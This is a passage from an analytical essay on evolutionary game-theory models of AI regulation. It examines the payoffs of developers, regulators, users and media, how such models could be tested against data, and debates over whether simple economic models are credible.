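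Their other support is a 51.9 per cent rise in the rate at which inspectors find problems since China began using credit ratings in inspections. The figure covers businesses in general and does not show whether compliance improved. If inspectors used to find problems in 10 of every 100 inspections and now find them in 15, they may have started choosing riskier companies while the number of violators stayed the same, or they may have kept choosing at random while the number of violators rose by half.

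Cheng and colleagues add that China's corporate credit index rose by 0.47 points (0.3 per cent) in a month, to 158.83, and describe law-abiding business as the market norm. They infer from this that their mechanism could work at national level. They describe their evidence more accurately in their limitations, where they list a lack of empirical evidence and propose to verify the framework with specific cases in future.

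Two of the papers on AI regulation mention Didi, the Chinese ride-hailing company. Cheng and colleagues mention its closure of a service after an incident as the kind of shock that can leave a system without a stable state. *The Criteria of Chinese Regulatory Framework on Artificial Intelligence* includes China's $1.19 billion fine against Didi in 2022 as an example of enforcement. Both events would fit many models. A closure could begin a cycle or be a company's last step before lasting compliance, and only a record of the company's later conduct and the regulators' response could distinguish the two.

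### Why a match is weak evidence

In 1994 Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz criticised how earth scientists used the words "verification" and "validation" for computer models. They argued that verifying a model means establishing that it is true, which is possible only in a closed system, where nothing outside the equations can affect the result. Groundwater is not a closed system, and neither is the AI industry, where a court ruling or a new chip can change the payoffs. A match with observation can *confirm* a model, in the sense of adding some support, but it cannot prove the model true, because another model may give the same result and two errors in one model may cancel out.

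This argument applies to every model of an open system, not only to evolutionary games. A match supports a model more when the model could easily have failed to match the case.

Li and colleagues' model could hardly fail to match a real case. A researcher codes a real industry as one of the model's eight corners by recording three yes-or-no facts: whether companies are truthful, whether users adopt their output and whether regulators act. The model has seven adjustable combinations of payoffs with which to match these three facts. With non-negative payoffs, it can make every corner stable except (1, 0, 0), where companies pay to be truthful although no users adopt their output and no regulators act.

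A rough calculation shows that a match is weak evidence for the model. Suppose the modeller knows nothing about the payoffs in advance and gives each of the seven corners the model allows a probability of 1/7. A sceptic with no theory gives each of the eight corners a probability of 1/8. If the industry turns out to be at one of the seven, the odds in favour of the model rise by a factor of 8/7, or 14 per cent. Ten independent matches would raise them by a factor of about 3.8. If the sceptic had also dismissed (1, 0, 0) as implausible, both would have given the same probabilities, and the matches would be no evidence for the model.

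The result changes if somebody measures the payoffs first. If the measured payoffs leave only (1, 1, 1) stable and the industry is found there, the odds favouring the model over the first sceptic's view rise eightfold. Any other lasting outcome would count heavily against the model.

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether evidence supports a theory more strongly when the theory came first. John Stuart Mill thought people were too impressed by successful predictions, since a fact has the same logical relation to a theory whichever came first. Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober argued in 2004 that timing can matter because of *overfitting*. A researcher who adjusts a model to known data may fit chance features of the data along with the real pattern, which makes the model predict badly. A successful prediction is therefore evidence that the researcher has not overfitted.

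John Worrall has argued that a fact can test a theory if the researcher did not use it to build the theory, regardless of when the fact became known. On this view, an old case can test a model of AI regulation. A research team could set the payoffs from contracts, price lists and legal texts, without looking at how the companies behaved, and then compare the predicted state with the historical one. The Douyin study does not meet this condition, because the researchers used Douyin's conduct to choose the payoffs.

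### Partial compliance as a test

The standard model does rule out any asymptotically stable split within a party. If 30 per cent of companies complied with a rule for many years, and the share returned to 30 per cent after every disturbance, the model would be wrong about that industry whatever payoffs it used.

The available figures on AI companies are suggestive at best. China requires companies to file certain algorithms and AI services with the authorities. Cheng and colleagues cite monitoring data from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, which show more than 5,100 core AI companies in the country. They write that fewer than 10 per cent of these companies meet the filing requirements.

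The figure may not measure compliance, even though it suggests partial compliance. The filing rules for generative AI cover services that are open to the public and able to influence opinion, so a company that makes software for factories may have nothing to file. An estimate of compliance would have to exclude such companies from the total.

Even an accurate share would describe only one moment, and a defender of the standard model could fairly reply that the industry is still in transition. That reply can be tested. Under the replicator equation, log(x/(1 − x)), where x is the share that complies, rises at a rate equal to the advantage of complying. If that advantage is constant, this quantity follows a straight line over time. So if 5 per cent of companies complied last year and 10 per cent comply now, compliance should pass 50 per cent in about three years and 90 per cent in about six.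 If it levelled off at 30 per cent instead, the defender would have to show what had changed in the payoffs or in the conduct of the other parties.

The defender could also say that the industry is in the middle of a cycle, like the one in the inspection game. To support this, a researcher would need records that cover more than one cycle and show inspections rising after violations do.

A better defence is that the companies differ. If large companies gain by filing and small ones lose by it, a modeller should treat them as two parties. Every large company may then comply while no small one does. If large companies make up 10 per cent of the industry, this gives a stable compliance rate of 10 per cent, even though all the companies within each party make the same choice.

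Tax collection shows that this pattern can last. The US Internal Revenue Service estimates that taxpayers voluntarily pay about 85 per cent of what they owe on time, and its estimates for years since 2001 range from about 82 to 85 per cent. People misreport about 1 per cent of their wages, from which employers deduct tax, but about 55 per cent of income that nobody else reports to the agency. These figures measure money rather than taxpayers, but they suggest that a steady overall rate can come from groups with very different incentives.

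However, a modeller who can divide companies into as many types as needed after seeing the data can fit any pattern of compliance. The modeller therefore has to fix the types beforehand, for example by size or by whether the company serves the public. If similar companies then kept making different choices at a steady rate, that would count against the standard model.

### What a real test would need

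A convincing test would begin before a policy change and include many companies and regulators. Suppose provincial offices inspect AI companies to check that they label AI-generated content. Some provinces plan to double the fine, and the others plan to keep it the same. A research team could measure the payoffs, publish its forecasts, and then compare the two groups of provinces.

The payoffs may be easier to measure than the long parameter tables suggest. As an earlier section explained, the stable corners of a three-party model depend on only twelve preferences, so to find them the team needs to know which strategy has the higher payoff in each case, but not by how much. It can estimate the cost of labelling from suppliers' prices and the fine from the law, but it also needs the likelihood of a fine. Zheng reports that Chinese internet regulators examined 8,608 websites and platforms in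 one year, issued warnings to 6,767 and imposed fines or similar penalties on 512. If the operators that received warnings had broken the rules, most violators paid no fine. In Li and colleagues' payoff table, by contrast, every untruthful company pays the full fine whenever regulators are active.

The team would also need rival models that rule out different outcomes. In Li and colleagues' equations, a gain in truthfulness, adoption or regulation never makes the other two less attractive, so a larger fine cannot leave any of the three shares lower than a smaller fine would. In the inspection game, regulators have a reason to inspect less when violations fall, so its forecasts differ. The numbers below come from the version of that game used in earlier sections, with a fine that already exceeds the gain from violating.

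| Model | Violations when the fine doubles | Inspections when the fine doubles | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues' model | No higher | No lower | Inspections fall |
| Inspection game, replicator equation | 20% on average, as before | Fall from 40% to 20% on average | Violations fall and stay lower |
| Inspection game, logit choice (σ = 1) | Fall from 21% to 12% | Fall from 53% to 30% | Violations stay the same |

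The provinces that kept the old fine would show what would have happened without the increase. The team would also have to observe both groups for longer than one cycle, since violations can drop sharply after a fine increase and then return.

A second experiment could test how users respond to regulation. In Li and colleagues' model, the users' equation does not contain the share of active regulators, so regulation affects users only after it has changed what companies do. In one version of Alalawi and colleagues' model, users can base their trust in an AI system on how effective regulators are, which leads to effective regulation and trustworthy AI if regulating is not too expensive. To compare the two assumptions, some provinces could publish their offices' inspection records while companies' conduct stayed the same. If adoption then rose where the records were good and fell where they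 were poor, Li and colleagues' equation for users would be missing a direct effect of regulation.

Researchers should also test the models against a forecast that needs no theory: next year's rates will be the same as this year's. A model that is no more accurate than this forecast may still explain something, but a government should not use it to set the size of a fine.

Governments change policies at different times, so researchers could compare US states that have passed AI laws with states that have not. Cheng and colleagues cite a count of 397 AI policy documents in US states since 2018, of which 140 were in force and 257 under discussion. States that pass such laws may already differ from those that do not, so the comparison would have to include trends from before each law. The number of states would matter more than the number of companies, because the reactions of 500 companies to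 the same state regulator are not 500 independent observations.

If a forecast failed, the team would still have to find out why. The payoffs might be wrong, the parties might not adjust as the equations assume, or an important party might be missing. Measuring the payoffs beforehand makes the first explanation easier to check, and records of individual companies can help with the second. If most companies that switched to compliance had seen competitors profit from it, imitation would be a plausible mechanism. If they all switched on the day the new fine took effect, they were probably responding to the law directly, and the replicator equation would describe their behaviour wrongly.

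## What can such models show about AI regulation?

Although nobody has yet tested the forecasts of a game model of AI regulation in the way the previous section described, these models are useful because a modeller has to write down who gains what from a policy, and the consequences are sometimes surprising. The clearest examples come from a group around The Anh Han at Teesside University and Manh Hong Duong at the University of Birmingham. They usually solve the replicator equations and then repeat the analysis with finite populations or learning agents, so readers can see which results depend on the learning rule.

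### Who has a reason to enforce the rules?

Alalawi and colleagues examine a common assumption in policy debates, that rules and penalties will make companies build safe AI and that users will then trust it. They ask what happens if regulators, like companies and users, do whatever benefits them most. This table gives the payoffs when a user trusts the system and adopts it.

| Developer | Regulator | User's payoff | Developer's payoff | Regulator's payoff |
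|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe | effective | b_U | b_P − c_P | b_R − c_R |
| safe | lax | b_U | b_P − c_P | b_R |
| unsafe | effective | εb_U | b_P − u | b_R − c_R − v |
| unsafe | lax | εb_U | b_P | b_R |

A developer pays c_P to be safe, and a regulator pays c_R to regulate effectively. An effective regulator also pays v to punish an unsafe developer, who loses u. Regulators earn b_R whenever a user adopts, for instance because their funding grows with the industry. ε measures how good an unsafe system is for its user. It is at most 1, and negative if the system does net harm. If the user refuses, a safe developer still pays c_P, an effective regulator still pays c_R, and everyone else gets zero.

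With x for the share of users who trust, y for the share of safe developers and z for the share of effective regulators, the three brackets in the replicator equations are

users: b_U[y + ε(1 − y)]

developers: uxz − c_P

regulators: −c_R − x(1 − y)v

The bracketed term for regulators is always negative, so regulators stop enforcing. Developers then save c_P by building unsafe systems. Users end up trusting unsafe systems if ε is positive and refusing all systems if it is negative. The penalty u doesn't affect this outcome, because no regulator is left to impose it.

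This result assumes that a regulator earns the same from an adopting user whether or not it enforces. The learning rule matters little, because the collapse follows whenever members of each party move toward the strategy that currently has the higher payoff, whether they copy peers with higher payoffs or switch directly to the best reply.

If ε is negative and nobody adopts, the regulator earns nothing. A regulator that plans ahead could avoid this outcome, much as a far-sighted company could leave the bad state in the misinformation model. With the values that Alalawi and colleagues mostly use, a single agency whose enforcement brought users back would earn 4 from each adoption and pay 0.5.

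### Paying regulators to catch violations

As a first remedy, Alalawi and colleagues consider a government reward for each unsafe developer that a regulator catches. Let R be the reward minus v, the cost of punishing. The regulators' bracket becomes x(1 − y)R − c_R, which is positive when violations are common and R is large enough.

If ε is positive, all users end up trusting, and developers and regulators then play an inspection game. With the values used in the model's simulations (R = 1.5, u = 1.5 and both costs 0.5), the unsafe share averages c_R/R and the share of effective regulators averages c_P/u, both one third. Alalawi and colleagues describe the motion as a stable limit cycle, a single loop that attracts nearby paths. But in these equations each starting point has its own loop, as in the earlier inspection game.

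The reward can't eliminate unsafe development, because regulators earn it only by catching violations. A larger reward does reduce unsafe development, even when the learning rule changes. The table gives the unsafe share, assuming every user trusts. The finite version has 100 developers and 100 regulators.

| Learning rule | Original values | R raised to 5 | Penalty u doubled to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
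| Replicator equation (average) | 33% | 10% | 33% |
| Finite populations, β = 0.1 | 34% | 25% | 27% |
| Logit choice, σ = 1 | 43% | 34% | 28% |

Raising the regulators' reward lowers unsafe development in all three rows, though by very different amounts. Doubling the developers' penalty lowers it in only two.

How much the reward can achieve depends on how much harm unsafe AI does. If ε is negative, the state with no trust, no safety and no enforcement is always stable, since regulators can't earn rewards when nobody adopts. For such risky systems, the state with full trust, safe developers and lax regulators is unstable because a developer there saves c_P by becoming unsafe, although Alalawi and colleagues list it as stable if u exceeds c_P.

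Trust can still last during the cycle. Developers are safe two thirds of the time on average, so users benefit on average from trusting them as long as an unsafe system harms a user less than twice as much as a safe one helps. For ε between −2 and 0, a path may therefore end either in the collapse or in a cycle with full trust, depending on where it starts.

In finite populations with rare mutations, however, Alalawi and colleagues found no trust when ε was negative. All developers become unsafe together for long periods, and users leave during one of them. How much risk the remedy can tolerate therefore depends on the learning rule.

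### Users who watch the regulators

The second remedy lets users see each regulator's reputation. A *conditional* user adopts only if the regulator is effective, so a lax regulator loses b_R. The developers' bracket stays the same, and the other two become

users: b_U z[y + ε(1 − y)]

regulators: b_R x + R x(1 − y) − c_R

Full trust, safe development and effective regulation now form a strict Nash equilibrium if u > c_P and b_R > c_R. Regulators need no reward for catching violators, because they enforce the rules to keep their users. With b_R = 4, this state is stable when the cost of regulation, c_R, is 0.5 and unstable when it is 5.

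At the higher cost of regulating, conditional trust can leave users worse off. Regulators do not enforce, so conditional users refuse systems that would have benefited them somewhat even if unsafe. Alalawi and colleagues found that adoption fell in this case. They recommend public investment in the capacity to assess AI systems, partly to lower the cost of regulating.

The remedy depends on free and accurate information about each regulator. Alalawi and colleagues accept that users would need to know which evaluation belongs to which AI system, and propose a register of models to provide this information. The remedy suits a market of competing auditors better than a country with a single regulator, where users can avoid a lax regulator only by giving up AI altogether.

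The outcome also depends on the starting point. With ε = −0.2, R = 0 and the lower cost of regulation, the replicator equation leads to full trust and safety if half of each party cooperates at the start. It does not if only 20 per cent of each cooperates, because developers gain from safety only when xz exceeds one third, and x never gets far above 0.2.

Alalawi and colleagues found that, in finite populations, cheap regulation with conditional trust led to the good outcome whether ε was positive or negative. This happens because the share of conditional users can grow by chance. When all regulators are lax, these users never adopt, so they earn the same as users who always refuse. Once their share is large, regulators gain by enforcing, and developers then gain by complying.

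The model does not let users trust without checking, as real users can. When every regulator is effective, a user who never checks gets the same payoff as a conditional user, so the share of conditional users can drift down. If q is that share, a regulator gains by enforcing only if q b_R > c_R. At the lower value of c_R, one conditional user in eight is enough. But if checking a regulator's reputation reduces a user's payoff even slightly, users who don't check do better, and the conditional share falls below that threshold.

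### Repeated use and the cost of checking

*Trust or Check?* addresses this problem by defining trust as checking less often. Its two parties, users and developers, meet for ten rounds in the simulations. Some users always adopt and some never do. Others play tit for tat, checking what the developer did and no longer adopting if it was unsafe. Two other strategies start like tit for tat but later check only a quarter of the time, one after three safe rounds and the other after three unsafe ones. Regulation is a fixed penalty v on unsafe developers, and the model does not include regulators who might stop enforcing it.

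In the replicator simulations, a developer gains 4 when a user adopts, safety costs 0.5 and the penalty for being unsafe is 0.1. A safe developer therefore earns 3.5 a round from any user who adopts. An unsafe developer earns 3.9 a round from a user who never checks, but averages 0.39 from one who does, because that user leaves after the first round. If no user refuses to adopt, unsafe developers earn more than safe ones once more than 89 per cent of users adopt without checking, so developers stay safe if about one user in nine checks.

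The stability analysis gives three lasting outcomes: unsafe systems that nobody adopts, unsafe systems that everyone adopts, and safe systems that everyone adopts. The last is stable only if the penalty exceeds the cost of safety. The cost of checking can be any positive amount, because nobody checks in that state. A mixed state whose shares lie between 0 and 1 is an unstable saddle, because two of its eigenvalues are equal and opposite, although the researchers give conditions under which they say it is stable.

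Checking by users matters when the penalty alone is too low to keep developers acting safely. While developers act safely, users who don't check avoid the cost of checking, and their numbers grow until unsafe behavior again gives developers a higher payoff. A lower checking cost slows this process but doesn't stop it. With a penalty of 0.1, the replicator simulations cycled when the checking cost was 0.5 and collapsed when it was 1, with nearly all users refusing.

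The researchers repeated the game with agents using *Q-learning*, a method in which each agent keeps a running estimate of what each strategy earns and usually picks the one with the highest estimate. Developers mostly stayed safe when the cost of checking was 1 and became unsafe when it was 2. When agents chose at random 10 per cent of the time, 56 per cent of developers were still safe at a cost of 2, partly because random choice kept some users checking. With faster learning and very little random choice, safety collapsed at a cost of 1. Raising the cost of checking made AI less safe under every setting, but the cost at which safety failed varied by a factor of two or more.

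### Media as a further party

Conditional users need someone to inform them. Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, add a fourth party, the "commentariat" of journalists and other opinion leaders. A commentator can investigate, which lowers their payoff by c_I but guarantees a correct recommendation, or guess and be wrong with probability p_w. Users either follow recommendations or never adopt the AI system. When users follow a recommendation, the commentator gains b_I in reputation if it is correct and loses c_w if it is wrong.

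Suppose first that commentators investigate developers. Users then avoid unsafe systems, so developers become safe, and regulators are left with nothing to catch. The state with investigating media, users who follow them, safe developers and lax regulators is stable if b_P > c_P and

p_w(b_I + c_w) > c_I

This follows from the eigenvalues that Balabanova and colleagues list. Their text gives the same conditions for a different corner, where developers are unsafe and regulators are effective, but developers there would gain by becoming safe.

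If commentators investigate regulators instead, a state in which all four parties cooperate can be stable. This requires the same condition on the media, plus u > c_P and b_R > c_R, as in Alalawi and colleagues' model of conditional trust. With p_w = 0.5 and c_w = 1, an investigation that costs 0.5 is worthwhile for any positive reputational benefit, but one that costs 5 needs a benefit above 9. In both versions, when ε is negative, the state in which nobody adopts, investigates, develops safely or regulates is also stable, so the outcome again depends on where the parties start.

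Here too, the good state is stable only if users cannot adopt blindly. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* lets users adopt blindly and makes them pay for reliable media. Users stop paying for information once developers are safe, so no state with safe developers and adopting users is stable. This produces the lasting cycle described earlier.

The same model shows how accurate the media must be. If every user follows a source that is right with probability q, a safe developer earns qb_c − c_c and an unsafe one earns (1 − q)b_c, where b_c is the developer's gain from adoption and c_c is the cost of safety. Developers therefore do better by being safe only if (2q − 1)b_c > c_c. A source that guesses at random gives them no reason to be safe. With q = 0.9 and b_c = 0.4, the cost of safety must be below 0.32. In the replicator simulations, cooperation broke down at a cost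 of about 0.25. It also declined in the finite-population simulations, but more gradually.

### What the dynamics add to a list of equilibria

As in the misinformation model, the strict Nash equilibria here follow from the payoff tables alone. If they were the only results, the evolutionary part of the model would add little.

The replicator equation adds information that a list of equilibria lacks, and the reward for catching violations is the best example. When ε is −1, the collapse is the only strict Nash equilibrium, so a modeller who looked only at strict equilibria would conclude that the reward fails for harmful AI. The replicator equation shows that trust can also persist alongside a cycle of enforcement and violation. A list that included mixed equilibria would contain the centre of that cycle, but it would not show that the system circles the centre or which starting points lead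 to the cycle.

The other additions concern history and time. They include the starting points from which conditional trust succeeds, chance escapes from collapse in a finite population, and the gradual loss of users who check. All of these depend on the learning rule, so a modeller should test them under a second rule.

### What a model can establish without data

The most secure claim in these papers is that large fines will not produce safe AI if regulators follow their own interests and earn nothing extra by enforcing. Alalawi and colleagues prove this, so no survey of companies is needed to confirm it. Anyone who still expects fines to work has to reject one of those assumptions about regulators, perhaps by arguing that officials enforce from a sense of duty.

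A model can also show that an outcome is possible. Balabanova and colleagues describe incentives under which safe AI persists without effective regulators, which refutes the claim that only the state could ever sustain it. Their model does not establish whether any real media market has such incentives.

Claims about the direction of an effect need more checking. Paying regulators more for each catch reduced unsafe development under three learning rules, for the values in the table above, but a larger fine did not reduce it under one of those rules. A paper can reasonably report a direction if it states the range of payoffs and the learning rules that it covers.

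The models also help researchers decide what to measure. They would need to know how much of its income a regulator would lose if it stopped enforcing the rules, what share of users check anything before adopting an AI system, whether the expected penalty for unsafe AI exceeds the cost of safety, and whether unsafe systems leave their users better or worse off.

These results don't provide a forecast or the right size for a fine. The condition u > c_P is not enough to set one because this model, like Li and colleagues', leaves out the chance of escaping detection. If real regulators caught one violation in ten, the fine would have to be more than ten times the cost of safety, and nobody has measured that cost or the rate of detection.

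A model's ranking of policies can also depend on its assumptions about costs. Balabanova and colleagues ask whether it is more effective for the media to investigate developers or regulators. In their model, investigating developers requires fewer conditions to work, because it doesn't need regulators. But they give both kinds of investigation the same cost. Suppose testing a developer's system costs 5 and reading a regulator's enforcement record costs 0.5. With b_I = 5, c_w = 1 and p_w = 0.5, an investigation is worth 3 to a commentator, so commentators would investigate regulators but not developers.

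### Are simple models credible or misleading?

Economists have argued for decades about what anyone can learn from models with assumptions this simple. Robert Sugden, an early user of evolutionary game theory in social theory, defends such models in *Credible Worlds*. He argues that a model describes an imaginary world rather than simplifying the real one, and that readers infer something about the real world because the imaginary one seems like it could exist. One of his examples is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which families with only mild preferences about their neighbours end up in separate districts. For Sugden, a credible model needs assumptions that are consistent with each other and fit what people know about how causes work.

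A later article, *Credible worlds, capacities and mechanisms*, compares this account with two others. One treats models as tools for isolating a single cause, and the other treats them as conceptual exploration that eventually contributes to explanatory theories. Exploration is the easiest of these roles to claim for models of AI regulation. Alalawi and colleagues describe their approach as a tool for thinking through what policymakers must assume when they expect a regulatory regime to work.

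Dani Rodrik defends simple models in *Economics Rules* (2015), arguing that economists need many of them because each applies only in some circumstances. The skill lies in choosing the right one by checking its critical assumptions, those that would change the conclusion if they were more realistic. In Alalawi and colleagues' second model, the absence of users who trust without checking is a critical assumption. The exact value of b_U isn't critical, because any positive value gives the same strict equilibria.

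The finance scholar Paul Pfleiderer is more suspicious of how people use such models. In *Chameleons* (2020), he calls a model a chameleon if its assumptions have a doubtful connection with the real world but people still apply its conclusions there. Foss (2014), in *Chameleon Models and Their Dangers*, quotes his account of how this starts. Someone builds a "bookshelf model" with terms that seem to refer to real things and assumptions not quite unrealistic enough for readers to dismiss. As a remedy, Pfleiderer proposes filtering a model's assumptions against what people already know before using it for policy.

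Some of the work on AI is open to this criticism. Balabanova and colleagues argue that data on regulation are scarce and AI is developing too fast to wait for them, so theoretical predictions can fill the gap. Pfleiderer rejects a similar argument, that models deserve equal standing until someone runs a definitive test. A lack of data does not make doubtful assumptions more credible.

*Chameleon models in economics*, a reply to Pfleiderer, argues that economists should test such models rigorously wherever they can, rather than reject them in advance for their assumptions. This is a strong objection, because filtering models by their assumptions relies on someone's judgement of what is realistic, which can be wrong. But barely any data exist for testing models of AI regulation, so for now we can only check their assumptions.

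The central assumption in Alalawi and colleagues' second remedy, that a regulator loses income when users distrust it, only partly passes the filter. Britain's AI Security Institute, which they cite under its earlier name as an example of public investment, is funded from the government budget. Private auditors are usually paid by the developers they audit, who may prefer lenient ones. The remedy could still work if developers lost customers by choosing an auditor with a bad reputation, but that would be a different model, in which developers choose their regulators.
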